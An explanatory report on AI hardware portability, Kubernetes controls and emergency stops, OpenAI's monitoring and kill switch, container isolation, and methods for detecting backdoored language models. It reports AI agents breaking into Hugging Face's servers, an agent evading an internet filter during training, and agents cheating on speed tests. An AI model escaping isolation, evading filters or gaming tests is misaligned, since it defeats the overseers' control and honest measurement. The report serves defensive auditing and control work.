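So only two of the 16 needed a substantially different version for the new chip, although Meta first had to build the compiler, which few operators could do. Meta now runs Triton kernels on MTIA-2i for about 60 types of model, where they account for half of the layers. Its matrix-multiplication kernels are about as fast as expert-written C++, but their speed comes partly from commands that Meta added to Triton for this chip and that would not run on others.

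### How much speed does portable code lose?

A kernel can give correct answers on a new chip and still be too slow to be worth using. The table compares Triton kernels with hand-tuned alternatives on Nvidia GPUs, using matrix-multiplication results from Yadav and colleagues and an attention result from Ringlein and colleagues. Mitra (2026), in *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton*, measured mixture-of-experts layers, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of a model.

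| Operation | Nvidia GPU | Hand-tuned alternative | Triton's speed relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | H100 | cuBLAS | 76–98% |
| Matrix multiplication | RTX PRO 6000 | cuBLAS | 92–101% |
| Matrix multiplication | B200 | cuBLAS | 62–70% |
| Attention, one request at a time | H100 | FlashAttention 3 | 99–106% |
| Mixture of experts, up to 512 tokens | A100 | Megablocks | 89–131% |
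| Mixture of experts, 2,048 tokens | A100 | Megablocks | 55–78% |

The gap in matrix multiplication is widest on the B200, a data-centre chip from a newer generation than the H100, where portable code runs at 62% of cuBLAS's speed. An operator using that code would need about 1.6 times as many GPUs to do the same multiplications in the same time. Nvidia can start tuning its libraries before a chip goes on sale, while developers of portable tools may have to catch up afterwards.

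Nvidia has also released CUDA Tile, its own simpler language for kernels. Yadav and colleagues found that an attention kernel written in CUDA Tile ran 1.9 times as fast as the Triton version on the B200. On the RTX PRO 6000, however, the kernel reached only 53% of the speed of FlashAttention-2, and CUDA Tile does not support the H100. A developer who chooses CUDA Tile for speed becomes more dependent on Nvidia, and even on particular Nvidia chips.

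The attention result took a lot of work. The IBM team's first Triton version reached only 19.7% of FlashAttention 3's speed on the H100. Processing related parts of a request together raised that to 49%, and after further changes to how the kernel divides and starts its work, it matched FlashAttention 3's speed. The team had previously spent nearly 24 hours tuning an attention kernel for each type of GPU. This time they tuned the kernel in advance and turned the results into simple rules. Some of these rules check whether the GPU is from Nvidia or AMD, so even this portable kernel contains a little code for each maker.

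These measurements show how using an open language affects speed on Nvidia's chips, but they don't show the cost of leaving Nvidia. Mitra's kernels passed all 162 tests on AMD's MI300X without changes, but Mitra did not measure their speed there. Ringlein and colleagues measured the speed of their kernels on an AMD GPU but found no competitive alternative to compare them with. A buyer choosing between chips would need to know the cost of running the same model on each, with the best software available for both.

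Small operators benefit from this work without doing any of it. The IBM kernel is now the default attention kernel for AMD GPUs in vLLM, so a hospital that installs vLLM on an AMD server gets it automatically.

### AI that writes the kernels

AI agents have made it much quicker to write kernels for a new chip. *GEAK* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent from AMD that writes Triton kernels for AMD's GPUs. The agent tests each attempt, uses the error messages to correct it and then tries to make it faster. On a set of 30 kernels that expert engineers had also written, it got 19 right, and these ran at 0.92 times the speed of the experts' versions on average. GPT-4.1 got none right when simply asked for the same kernels.

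A year later, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reported that agents wrote kernels much faster than those in FlashInfer. People redirected agents that got stuck and set rules to stop them from cheating on the speed tests, but wrote none of the kernel code.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model had ported Claude to run on AMD GPUs in about three days, writing or converting almost all of the kernels. Anthropic estimated from its experience with earlier chips that the same work would have taken dozens of engineers 6 to 12 months.

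Tom's Hardware notes that the three days cover only one model's prompt processing, the step in which the model reads its input, on AMD's MI355X. Anthropic described the result as "a useful level of performance" but did not compare its speed with Nvidia's. Reaching the best possible speed may take much longer. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), also from November, says that state-of-the-art kernels still take expert teams months for each chip design.

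A simple example shows why both the time and the speed matter. Suppose an operator spends $100 million a year on Nvidia GPUs, and a rival sells chips with the same peak speed for 20% less. If the ported software gets 90% as much work out of each chip, the operator needs 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as many chips. The yearly cost is then:

$100 million × 0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $89 million.

The operator saves $11 million a year by switching. A nine-month port by 36 engineers, each costing $400,000 a year, would cost about $10.8 million, nearly all of the first year's savings. A three-day port would avoid most of that cost. But if the ported software gets only 75% as much work out of each chip, the new chips cost about $107 million a year, and switching loses money even if the port is free.

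Nvidia replies that AI helps its own platform too. Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice-president who led the creation of CUDA, told reporters in March 2026 that AI coding is "accelerating CUDA adoption", because agents also write and improve CUDA code. Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* (2026) reports his example of how much speed software can add, in which 400 Nvidia engineers spent four months making DeepSeek-R1 run four times as fast on the same hardware. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April that nobody knows Nvidia's chips better than Nvidia does.

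Agents may well bring more people to CUDA, as Buck argues, without making it harder to leave. If good kernels become easy to write for every chip, Nvidia's large stock of CUDA code will be worth less even as it grows. Huang's argument is stronger, since Nvidia knows things about its closed hardware that an outside agent has to find out by experiment. Still, *Ask, Don't Equip* reports that for many input sizes, Nvidia's own production kernels fall well short of what the hardware can do, which leaves room for others to do better.

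Agents also need chips to test their code on. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware, found that a constant shortage of GPUs inside AMD had held back this kind of development. A hospital with one Nvidia server has no AMD chips to test a port on, however little the code costs to write.

Faster porting frees other operators only if someone publishes the resulting code. Anthropic can keep private the kernels that Claude wrote for Anthropic's models. Its agreement with AMD may help more people, because the two companies plan to use Claude to speed up ROCm's development, and most of ROCm is open source.

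### What stays with the chipmaker

Portable software mainly restores operators' ability to switch chip makers. It can also let them inspect and change more of their software. For example, an operator who moves from Nvidia to AMD replaces the closed cuBLAS library with rocBLAS, an open one that does the same job.

AMD and Nvidia both supply the firmware for their GPUs as binary files without source code. Open operating systems often include such files because the hardware won't work without them. The source code of one, DragonFly BSD, contains an Nvidia licence that allows certain binary files to be distributed only if nobody modifies them. The licence also forbids users to reverse engineer the files, try to obtain their source code or run them on another maker's processors. An operator of either company's GPUs who wants to know what the firmware does has to rely on the maker and on tests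 from outside.

Portable software also doesn't increase the supply of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia had committed $390 billion to future supplies and manufacturing capacity by late October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Most of the increase was for several years of memory supply. Nvidia's rivals need memory for their AI chips too, so these orders could limit how many they can build.

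Anthropic needed about three days to get part of one model running on AMD's hardware. It agreed in July 2026 to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next-generation GPUs, and expects the first in the first half of 2027.

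## What does an open orchestrator let an operator see, limit and stop?

An orchestrator such as Kubernetes shares out chips among jobs, whichever company makes the chips. Kubernetes belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. *Kubernetes cements role as AI & cloud native backbone* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 66% of organisations hosting generative AI models used Kubernetes for some or all of their inference (answering requests), according to the CNCF's January 2026 survey. *AI Conformant Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) clusters* (Sabbour and Zhang, 2025) cites a separate Linux Foundation survey that puts the share using Kubernetes for custom AI systems at 58%.

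The 66% excludes organisations that only call someone else's model over the internet. It may also be too high for those that do host models, because 98% of the organisations surveyed had already adopted cloud-native technologies, the family of tools that includes Kubernetes, according to CNCF's *Kubernetes Fuels AI Growth Organizational Culture Remains the Decisive Factor* (2026).

### From a request to a running program

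A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines that share a control plane, the set of programs that manages them. To start vLLM, an administrator sends the control plane a description of the desired result, such as one copy of a certain container with eight GPUs. Kubernetes starts containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run together on one machine.

Every such request goes to a program called the API server. Kubernetes documents the checks it makes in *Controlling Access to the Kubernetes API*. The whole path has six steps:

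1. The API server identifies the sender, for example from a certificate or a token. Kubernetes keeps no list of human users, so the hospital's own login system often supplies the identity.
2. It checks whether the sender has permission for this action on this object. A policy might let Bob read the pods of one project but not change them. If the operator has set up several permission modules, approval from one is enough.
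3. Admission controllers examine the contents of the request, and can change or reject it. They might refuse a container from an unapproved source, for instance. Here a single rejection is final.
4. The API server stores the approved description in the cluster's database.
5. The scheduler picks a machine with enough free memory, processors and GPUs.
6. The kubelet, an agent on that machine, has the container downloaded and started.

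Administrators usually create a Deployment, which specifies how many pods to keep running. A controller then creates the pods and replaces any that disappear.

If only half of a large training job's pods fit on the free machines, those pods can hold their GPUs while doing nothing. Gang scheduling makes the whole group wait until a minimum number fit. Vaughan-Nichols expects Kubernetes 1.38, due on December 16, 2026, to bring this feature closer to stable status (*Kubernetes Is Strengthening its Position as the AI Platform of Choice*, 2026). Operators who need it sooner can install Kueue, an open-source add-on.

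### How a container gets a GPU

The older method relies on a device plugin, a program from the chipmaker that runs on each machine and reports how many GPUs that machine has. A pod requests a number of GPUs, and the plugin gives the kubelet the instructions for making them available inside the container. The scheduler only counts GPUs, so it treats a small one and a large one as equal unless the administrator labels the machines.

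With the newer method, Dynamic Resource Allocation, the chipmaker's driver publishes a description of every device, so a pod can request a particular device model or amount of memory. The core of this system became stable in Kubernetes 1.34 (Kubernetes, 2025). Version 1.37 made it easier to adopt by letting pods written for the old method get their GPUs through the new one without changes.

The same release gave operators a stable way to withdraw a single GPU. An administrator can put a "taint" on a device, which keeps new pods off it (Kubernetes, 2026). Kubernetes can also evict the pods already using the device, unless they are configured to tolerate the taint. If one of a hospital's eight GPUs is faulty, the hospital can take it out of service and keep the other seven working.

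Both methods still need the chipmaker's software. k0s' *Kubernetes AI conformance* documents GPU support in k0s, a small open-source version of Kubernetes. The test cluster used Nvidia's programs to start GPU containers, advertise the GPUs and report their condition. In March 2026 Nvidia said it would donate its driver for Dynamic Resource Allocation to the Kubernetes project, according to Computer Weekly's *KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe 2026* (2026). That driver connects Kubernetes to the GPU driver, which remains partly closed-source.

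### What the controls miss

Operators often divide a cluster into namespaces, such as one for radiology and one for research. The table lists the main controls an operator can apply, what happens if nobody sets them up, and where each fails.

| Control | What it does | If nobody sets it up | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based permissions | Limit who may do what to which objects | The API server allows every request, though most installers turn permissions on | Someone who may create pods in a namespace can usually use one to read the passwords stored there |
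| Admission policies | Limit what a new or changed object may contain | A pod may ask for full access to its machine | They don't act on requests that only read, or on pods that are already running |
| Network policies | Limit which pods and outside addresses a pod can reach | Every pod can reach every other pod | They have no effect if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce them |
| Quotas | Cap the GPUs, memory and other resources a namespace can use | One team can take everything | Lowering a quota doesn't stop pods that are already running |
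| Audit logs | Record who asked the API server to do what | The API server keeps no audit log | They don't show what happens inside a container |

Role-based permissions can only add rights. If two roles let Bob delete pods, he can still delete them after losing one of the roles, so an administrator who wants to stop him has to find both.

Network policies matter most to a hospital that wants to keep patient data inside. A policy that forbids outgoing connections would do part of what the Bonn team did for its radiology model. But the API server accepts the policy even when the network software doesn't enforce it, so the hospital should test the policy by trying to connect to an outside address from inside the pod.

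People with administrator rights can get around many of these controls. For example, admission policies have normally been objects in the cluster, so an administrator could delete them. Cloud Native Now's *Kubernetes v1.37 Enhances Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a beta feature that loads these policies from files when the API server starts. Someone who can change objects in the cluster but cannot edit those files then cannot remove the policies.

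An audit log could show that an employee opened a command line inside the vLLM container at 2 a.m., but not what a doctor asked the model. If the hospital wants a record of questions and answers, and its privacy rules allow one, it has to log them in the gateway or the inference engine.

Finding the cause of a failure is hard even with good records. Scheinert and colleagues deliberately caused four types of fault in their eight-machine service and tested 24 automated methods for locating them. Methods that combined several types of data did best, while those that relied on traces, which follow one request from program to program, largely failed. An inference engine processes many requests together inside one service, so there is little for a trace to follow, and the software running on the GPU exposes little of its state.

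Slow diagnosis reduces availability, the share of time that a service works:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair).

A service that fails once every 720 hours and takes eight hours to repair is available 98.9% of the time. If better diagnosis cuts the repair to one hour, availability rises to 99.9%.

### Slurm, the alternative for training

Slurm was built for jobs that end, unlike Kubernetes, which was developed around services that run indefinitely. A researcher submits a script that specifies how many machines and GPUs the job needs and for how long. Slurm's central controller queues the job, waits until all the resources it needs are free, and starts all its parts together, so Slurm doesn't need a separate gang-scheduling feature. An agent on each machine runs the job under the researcher's own Linux account, so ordinary file permissions apply.

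Slurm's defaults are permissive too. Users can see one another's jobs. Per-team limits work only if the operator sets up an accounting database and turns on enforcement. Unless the operator also turns on device confinement, a job may be able to use GPUs that Slurm allocated to someone else. These defaults are less of a problem for a laboratory whose researchers trust one another than for a company that rents machines to strangers.

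Cancelling a Slurm job works much like deleting a pod. Slurm signals the job's processes to end, waits 30 seconds by default, and then kills them. It doesn't start a replacement, because the researcher requested one run and not a permanent service.

### An emergency stop at the hospital

Suppose the hospital's model starts putting one patient's details into answers about another, and the administrator decides to stop it. The administrator has to delete the Deployment or set its number of copies to zero, because deleting only the pod would make the Deployment create a new one immediately. If the hospital uses a tool such as Argo CD, which makes the cluster match a stored file, someone should pause the tool first, since it may restore the Deployment.

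Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* sets out what happens to the pod next:

- **At 0 seconds**, the API server records a deadline. The kubelet runs any clean-up command the hospital has defined, then sends the main process a signal to finish. Meanwhile the control plane marks the pod as not ready, so load balancers stop sending it regular traffic.
- **Up to 30 seconds**, the default grace period, the model may continue with answers it has already begun.
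- **At 30 seconds**, the kubelet has any remaining processes killed. They cannot ignore this signal. A clean-up command that is still running gets two extra seconds, once.
- **After that**, the API server deletes its record of the pod.

If the kubelet restarts while processes are still ending, the full grace period starts again. With a 30-second grace period, a restart at second 29 would delay the kill until about second 59, plus the time the restart takes.

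The administrator can choose a shorter grace period or force the deletion. A forced deletion removes the API server's record at once, without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the pod has stopped. If the machine has lost its connection to the control plane, the model may still be running on it after the pod is no longer listed. Stopping the kubelet doesn't stop the model either, because the containers keep running without it. The administrator then has to go to the machine, and may have to cut the power.

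Even a successful stop leaves some things in place. The weights are still on the server's disk, and any copies staff have made still exist. A database password the hospital gave the service keeps working until someone changes it, which matters if an intruder has copied it. Jobs on another cluster also continue, because each cluster has its own API server. The hospital needs a list of all of these before an emergency, since each Kubernetes cluster keeps a record only of what runs in it.

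### OpenAI's 35-second stop

OpenAI has to stop jobs across a much larger system. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the controls OpenAI tightened after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. One of them, Control Room, is a central service that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room stops a job. Control Room gives each job an ID at the start, and the job sends that ID with every request for model output. The inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, every engine refuses further requests from that job. The delay comes from a cache, which stores answers temporarily so that Control Room doesn't have to process every check afresh. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

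Control Room's 35 seconds are close to Kubernetes' default of 30, but Kubernetes ends the program itself, while Control Room cuts a job off from its models. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's own program may keep running. A script that a model had already written and launched could continue until someone stopped it separately.

If Control Room goes down, the engines reject all requests and research stops, whereas existing pods keep running if a Kubernetes control plane goes down. A hospital would usually prefer the Kubernetes behavior because doctors would keep their service during a fault, but the administrator would lose the normal way to stop the model just when something is wrong.

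OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write their own job code and often change it, while nearly all research uses the same few paths to a model. A hospital could do the same by giving every application an ID and having its gateway check that ID. It could then cut off one faulty application while the others keep using the model. Both NGINX and vLLM are open source, so the hospital would not need a vendor's permission to build this.

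A fast stop helps only once someone has decided to use it. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes a training run in September 2026 in which an agent got around a weak internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop didn't work as expected, and staff were unsure whether to end the run. They stopped it by hand two and a half hours later, a delay that makes the difference between a 35-second stop and an instant one negligible.

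OpenAI's monitors can now trigger a stop automatically if a problem is severe enough. This removes the hesitation but makes false alarms more disruptive, and OpenAI has not published how often they occur.

### Containers are a weak wall

All containers on a machine share its Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and those that use Nvidia GPUs also share Nvidia's driver. A flaw in either may let one user or team reach the data of another on the same machine. Permissions and quotas don't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't have to send the API server a request.

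In July 2025 Nvidia fixed a flaw of this kind in its Container Toolkit, the open-source software that connects containers to GPUs. The toolkit ran a helper program with full rights over the machine, and this program accepted settings from the container it was preparing. With no barrier between the helper and untrusted settings, an attacker could build a container whose settings made the helper load the attacker's code. Operators had to install Nvidia's update to get the fix. An admission policy that allowed only trusted containers would also have blocked most attackers.

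Attackers took over Ray clusters that some operators had left open to the internet, and used their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Ray's developers had assumed that it would run on a trusted network, so its job interface ran code for anyone who could reach it, without requiring a password. The developers later added an optional login, but operators could have prevented the attacks with any version by blocking outside connections. InfoQ's *KubeCon NA 2025* notes that Ray isolates processes from each other inside containers, but this does not replace controls on who can submit a job.

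Sharing a GPU adds another risk. Operators can split some Nvidia GPUs into partitions with separate memory. They can also let several containers take turns on one GPU, which is simpler. But then the hardware doesn't separate the containers' memory, and one container's crash can affect the others.

A virtual machine is a stronger boundary than a container because it has its own kernel. OpenAI now combines sandboxes and virtual machines with network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. CNCF (2026) is less cautious and promises that Kubernetes' sandboxes let AI agents work "without the chance of escaping their assigned limits". But the agents that reached Hugging Face had also started inside restrictions meant to isolate them.

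### Openness, skill and managed services

Few of the controls described so far depend on open code. A closed orchestrator could offer permissions, quotas, logs and a stop command, and OpenAI built Control Room for its own use. But open code lets an operator find out exactly why the scheduler rejected a job, and keep running Kubernetes without a supplier's consent.

Open-source code also lets every operator use a repair that one of them makes. Kubernetes' developers have traditionally designed it for clusters of up to 5,000 machines, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has been working towards 100,000. Vaughan-Nichols reports that in an AWS test with a million pods, one bottleneck made some operations wait more than half a second. AWS cut the wait to two milliseconds, and the fix is in Kubernetes 1.37. The fault was likely to be found only in enormous clusters, though, so the fix makes no noticeable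 difference to a hospital with one server.

The hospital is more likely to lack people who know how to set up the controls. TechTarget's *KubeCon EU 2026* describes teams that spend too much time connecting and patching Kubernetes, and cloud companies that sell services to hide this work. In a managed service, the cloud company runs the control plane. Sabbour and Zhang show that an administrator can create a cluster on Microsoft's service with one command, and that the service installs the driver, device plugin and monitoring tool for some Nvidia GPUs. According to Google Cloud's *Why AI conformance matters for your GKE clusters*, some AI features on Google's service are on by default, while others, such as Kueue, are optional.

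The customer of a managed Kubernetes service still sets permissions and can delete a pod, but the cloud company chooses which API server settings the customer may change and can suspend the whole account. A hospital that runs its own Kubernetes could have more control than that customer, but without a specialist it probably has less, because nobody will notice if the network policies do nothing or the audit log is off. If the law requires patient data to stay in the building, the cost of running the model includes hiring that specialist.

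### Moving to another cloud

Because many companies offer Kubernetes, a customer can in principle take its job descriptions to another provider. AI jobs proved harder to move than ordinary ones. In a conference presentation, Kuo, Tang and colleagues blamed fragmentation, since some of what AI jobs require lies outside the core of Kubernetes and the existing compatibility tests didn't cover it.

CNCF therefore started an AI conformance programme in November 2025. A certified platform must support certain features for a given Kubernetes version, including Dynamic Resource Allocation, gang scheduling, standard GPU measurements and isolated access to GPUs. New requirements begin as recommendations and may later become compulsory. The number of certified platforms grew from 18 at launch to 31 in March 2026, including France's OVHcloud and China's JD Cloud.

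Vendors initially assessed themselves. Kuo (2026), in *[Announcement] Transitioning WG AI Conformance to a SIG Arch Subproject*, lists the self-certification process among the group's achievements. CNCF said in March that it would move to automated tests. Some of the evidence is public, so a customer can check it. For example, the k0s evidence comes from a cluster of two machines with one Nvidia T4, an older and fairly small GPU. It shows that the features work, but provides little evidence of how they would handle a training job on thousands of GPUs.

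A hospital's whole service may not work on another conformant platform, because it also depends on its provider's storage, login system and network settings. Conformance also doesn't make kernels compiled for Nvidia's GPUs run on AMD's. Sabbour and Zhang are therefore too optimistic when they write that applications built for one conformant platform work on any other.

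## Can open code and open weights be audited?

An auditor of a hospital's AI system may ask what the code does, whether the program on the server was built from that code, and what the trained model will do. Anyone with enough time can read open code, and can often rebuild the program to check whether it matches the one on the server. Open weights let an auditor run far more tests than an online service would allow, but nobody can test every possible input.

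### Do many readers make code safe?

People may have the right to read open code without ever doing so. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people read a program, each fault will be easy for one of them to spot. Yet half of the known faults that Liu and colleagues found in the packages behind language models had existed for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them.

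Both sides of this argument cite the xz backdoor of 2024. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and for years a single volunteer maintained it. From late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes and gradually gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published two versions containing a backdoor. The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux servers through SSH, the standard way to log in remotely.

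Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first of these releases. He found it while investigating why SSH logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual, not while reviewing xz. By then, the backdoor had reached mostly test versions and frequently updated versions of Linux.

Openness helped Freund trace the slow login to xz's files and show others what he found. But nobody had caught the backdoor by reading the code. Part of it was hidden in compressed test files, which look like noise. The script that unpacked them was in the archive that people download to install xz, but not in the public repository where developers review changes.

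AI makes it much cheaper to read code. If each line is about ten tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and the model costs $3 per million tokens, reading all 392 million lines in Cesarano and Monperrus's reference stack once would cost about $12,000. A mid-sized company could afford that, but a single reading won't find every fault, and people still have to confirm the reports and write the fixes.

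Attackers can also afford to audit open code with AI models. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, an open-source language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks.

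The maintainers of an open project can run such an audit before each release, while attackers usually have to wait until the code is public. The maintainers lose this lead once they publish a fix, because anyone can compare the old and new code to find the fault. A hospital that takes a month to install updates may therefore be at more risk after an audit than before it.

Many developers also ignore public warnings. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged. More than 5,000 open-source repositories on GitHub referred to 3,757 of them (22.1%). The researchers then searched 1,156 program files for recurring ways of loading these models, and found no pattern that checked where a model came from. Some flagged models are not malicious and only use a file format that can run code when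 a program loads it. A model that nobody loads also does little harm.

### Rebuilding a program to check it

An auditor learns little from reading vLLM's source code if the server runs different code. Compilers and packaging tools turn source code into the files that people install, and an attacker who controls those tools can add code that the source doesn't contain.

A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same source code and tools gives exactly the same file. The maintainers publish the source and the exact version of each tool. An outsider then builds the program on a separate machine and compares the file's hash with that of the published file. If the hashes match, the published file is the same as the one the outsider built. Developers must first remove harmless differences between builds, such as the date that some tools write into each file.

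Rebuilding xz and comparing its hash with the released program's would have exposed the backdoor only if an outsider had built from the public repository, which would have produced a clean program with a different hash. The release archive contained the backdoor, so a build from it would have produced the same compromised program and a matching hash.

The hospital can try this with the open parts of its system, such as vLLM and Kubernetes, but not with closed parts such as Nvidia's cuBLAS library.

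### Why nobody can rebuild a large model exactly

Training resembles a software build in that it turns data and code into a file of weights, but two runs with the same data and code normally produce different files, partly because of how computers round numbers.

A computer's standard 64-bit format for decimals keeps about 16 significant digits. If 1e16 means 1 followed by 16 zeros, the order of addition changes the answer:

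(1e16 − 1e16) + 1 = 1

1e16 + (−1e16 + 1) = 0

At this size the format can store only even whole numbers, so in the second line the computer rounds −1e16 + 1 back to −1e16, and the 1 disappears. In the first line, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1, so the 1 is kept.

A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and may add their partial results in whatever order they finish. That order can change from one run to the next, and because each addition is rounded, so can the total. Much of AI training uses 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits, so the rounding is coarse.

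The differences start out tiny, but each training step begins from the weights that the last step produced. Suppose two runs differ by one part in 10 million and the gap grows by 1% at every step. After about 1,600 steps, the gap is as large as the number itself:

1.01^1,620 ≈ 10 million.

Real gaps don't grow this steadily, and the two finished models usually score about the same on tests. Their weights still differ, so their hashes do too. Engineers can force a fixed order of addition on identical machines, though this usually slows training. Others can then repeat a small model's training run, but this is much harder with thousands of GPUs, some of which will fail during the run.

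Cesarano and Monperrus explain that if an attacker takes over a training cluster and plants a backdoor, an auditor who repeats the training elsewhere will get a different hash. But the hashes would also differ if the original run had been honest, so the mismatch isn't evidence of tampering.

One proposal is to use ordinary hashes to check the steps before and after training, since cleaning the data, converting the file format and compressing the weights can all give the same result each time. Only the training itself would then need a different check. Auditors could repeat it and see whether the new model falls within the expected range of results, or special hardware could sign a record of what ran. Neither method yet works at the scale of the largest training runs.

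Running a finished model is easier to repeat. According to *DeepSeek が自前の推論基盤を公開した意味* (technews, 2026), DeepSeek's open-source inference engine, DeepInfer, has a setting for Nvidia GPUs that keeps results the same regardless of which other requests are in the batch. If the random seed is also fixed, the same input should always give the same output. If a hospital records its settings, an auditor with the same weights and a similar machine could rerun the input to check whether the model gave a disputed answer.

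### What do signatures prove?

An operator who cannot rebuild a file can at least check who produced it. The table shows three kinds of evidence and their limits.

| Evidence | What it proves if valid | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to one whose hash the operator already has | Who made the file, and how |
| Signature | Someone with the signer's secret key approved this exact file | Whether the signer was honest, and whether someone had stolen the key |
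| Attestation | The signer stated how, where and from what someone built the file | Whether the statement is true |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), one of two open standards that cover attestations, ranks how far an operator can trust a record of a build. At the first level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the project's build scripts, so a malicious script cannot forge the record.

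The other standard, in-toto, covers a series of steps. The project's owner publishes a plan that lists the required steps and who may sign each one. Whoever performs a step signs a statement listing the hashes of the files that went in and came out. An operator can then check that the file that left testing is the one that entered packaging, which would reveal a swap in between.

Model signing applies the same idea to weights. A large model may consist of dozens of files, so the tool computes a hash for each and signs the list of hashes. The hospital can then detect a changed file even if it downloaded the model from a mirror. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study that found very few signatures and incomplete records of origin on Hugging Face.

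All of these methods require users to trust the signer. An attacker who controls a project's build system can sign malicious code with the project's real key, as happened with LiteLLM in 2026. An operator can reduce this risk for ordinary programs by asking a second party to rebuild and sign the same file, since the attacker would then have to take over both build systems. Nobody can yet do this for a large model, because the second party's training run would produce different weights.

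### What can an auditor learn from the weights?

An auditor who has the weights can at least be sure the model stays the same between tests. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. Users could not return to the earlier version. A hospital with its own copy of the weights can ask the same 1,000 questions before and after changing other parts of its system, and know that the model didn't cause any difference in the answers.

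Auditors can also record the activations, which are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. They can change these numbers to see how the model's answers change. They can also run millions of tests without the developer knowing which questions they asked.

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights are a promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China. Each country's researchers can test the same file without having to trust the developer or each other. That is an advantage over closed models, but testing works best for behaviour that the researchers already know to look for. If a developer has trained a model to behave normally except when a secret word or phrase, called a trigger, appears in the input, ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it.

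### Scanning for hidden triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for such triggers without knowing what they are. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to repeat the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner collects this leaked text and tries pieces of it as triggers. It then ranks the pieces by signs such as whether the model's attention to them is unusual and whether its answers suddenly become very predictable.

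*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

A backdoor scanner with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when it scans a whole hub. Suppose 300 of Hugging Face's 3 million models contain a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of clean models. It would flag 264 backdoored models and about 30,000 clean ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged models would contain a backdoor. The scanner is more useful to a hospital that wants to check one model and has time to investigate an alarm.

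Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models have more than a trillion. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer. It has more trouble with a trigger that makes a model write insecure code, because the code is different each time.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method from the University of Bonn that doesn't depend on memorised text. The researchers take a second model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the second model learns only the suspect model's normal behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for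 those where the activations differ most.

The team tested the method on eight backdoored models, four of which other researchers had made. Prompts that set off the backdoor stood out from ordinary ones by 7 to 205 standard deviations. A real auditor doesn't have those prompts, so the team also ranked 518 groups of prompts on many topics to see whether groups related to the trigger came near the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. An auditor might learn that a model behaves strangely around some topic without finding the exact trigger. This works only if the test prompts include something close to the trigger, and the team had added a few such groups by hand.

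Auditors may even be able to find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fixed a statistical rule in advance and applied it to the weights of two small models. The rule identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the rule, it no longer ranked the trigger first overall, although traces remained in parts of each model. Attackers can also download published scanners and keep adjusting a model until it passes.

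An auditor can detect a trigger without knowing how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied models that switched from English to French or German after a certain sequence of words. The researchers broke the models' activations down into simpler features and used these to recognise the triggered prompts almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger often didn't control the change of language, but turning off some other features did suppress it.

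### A test with 56 altered models

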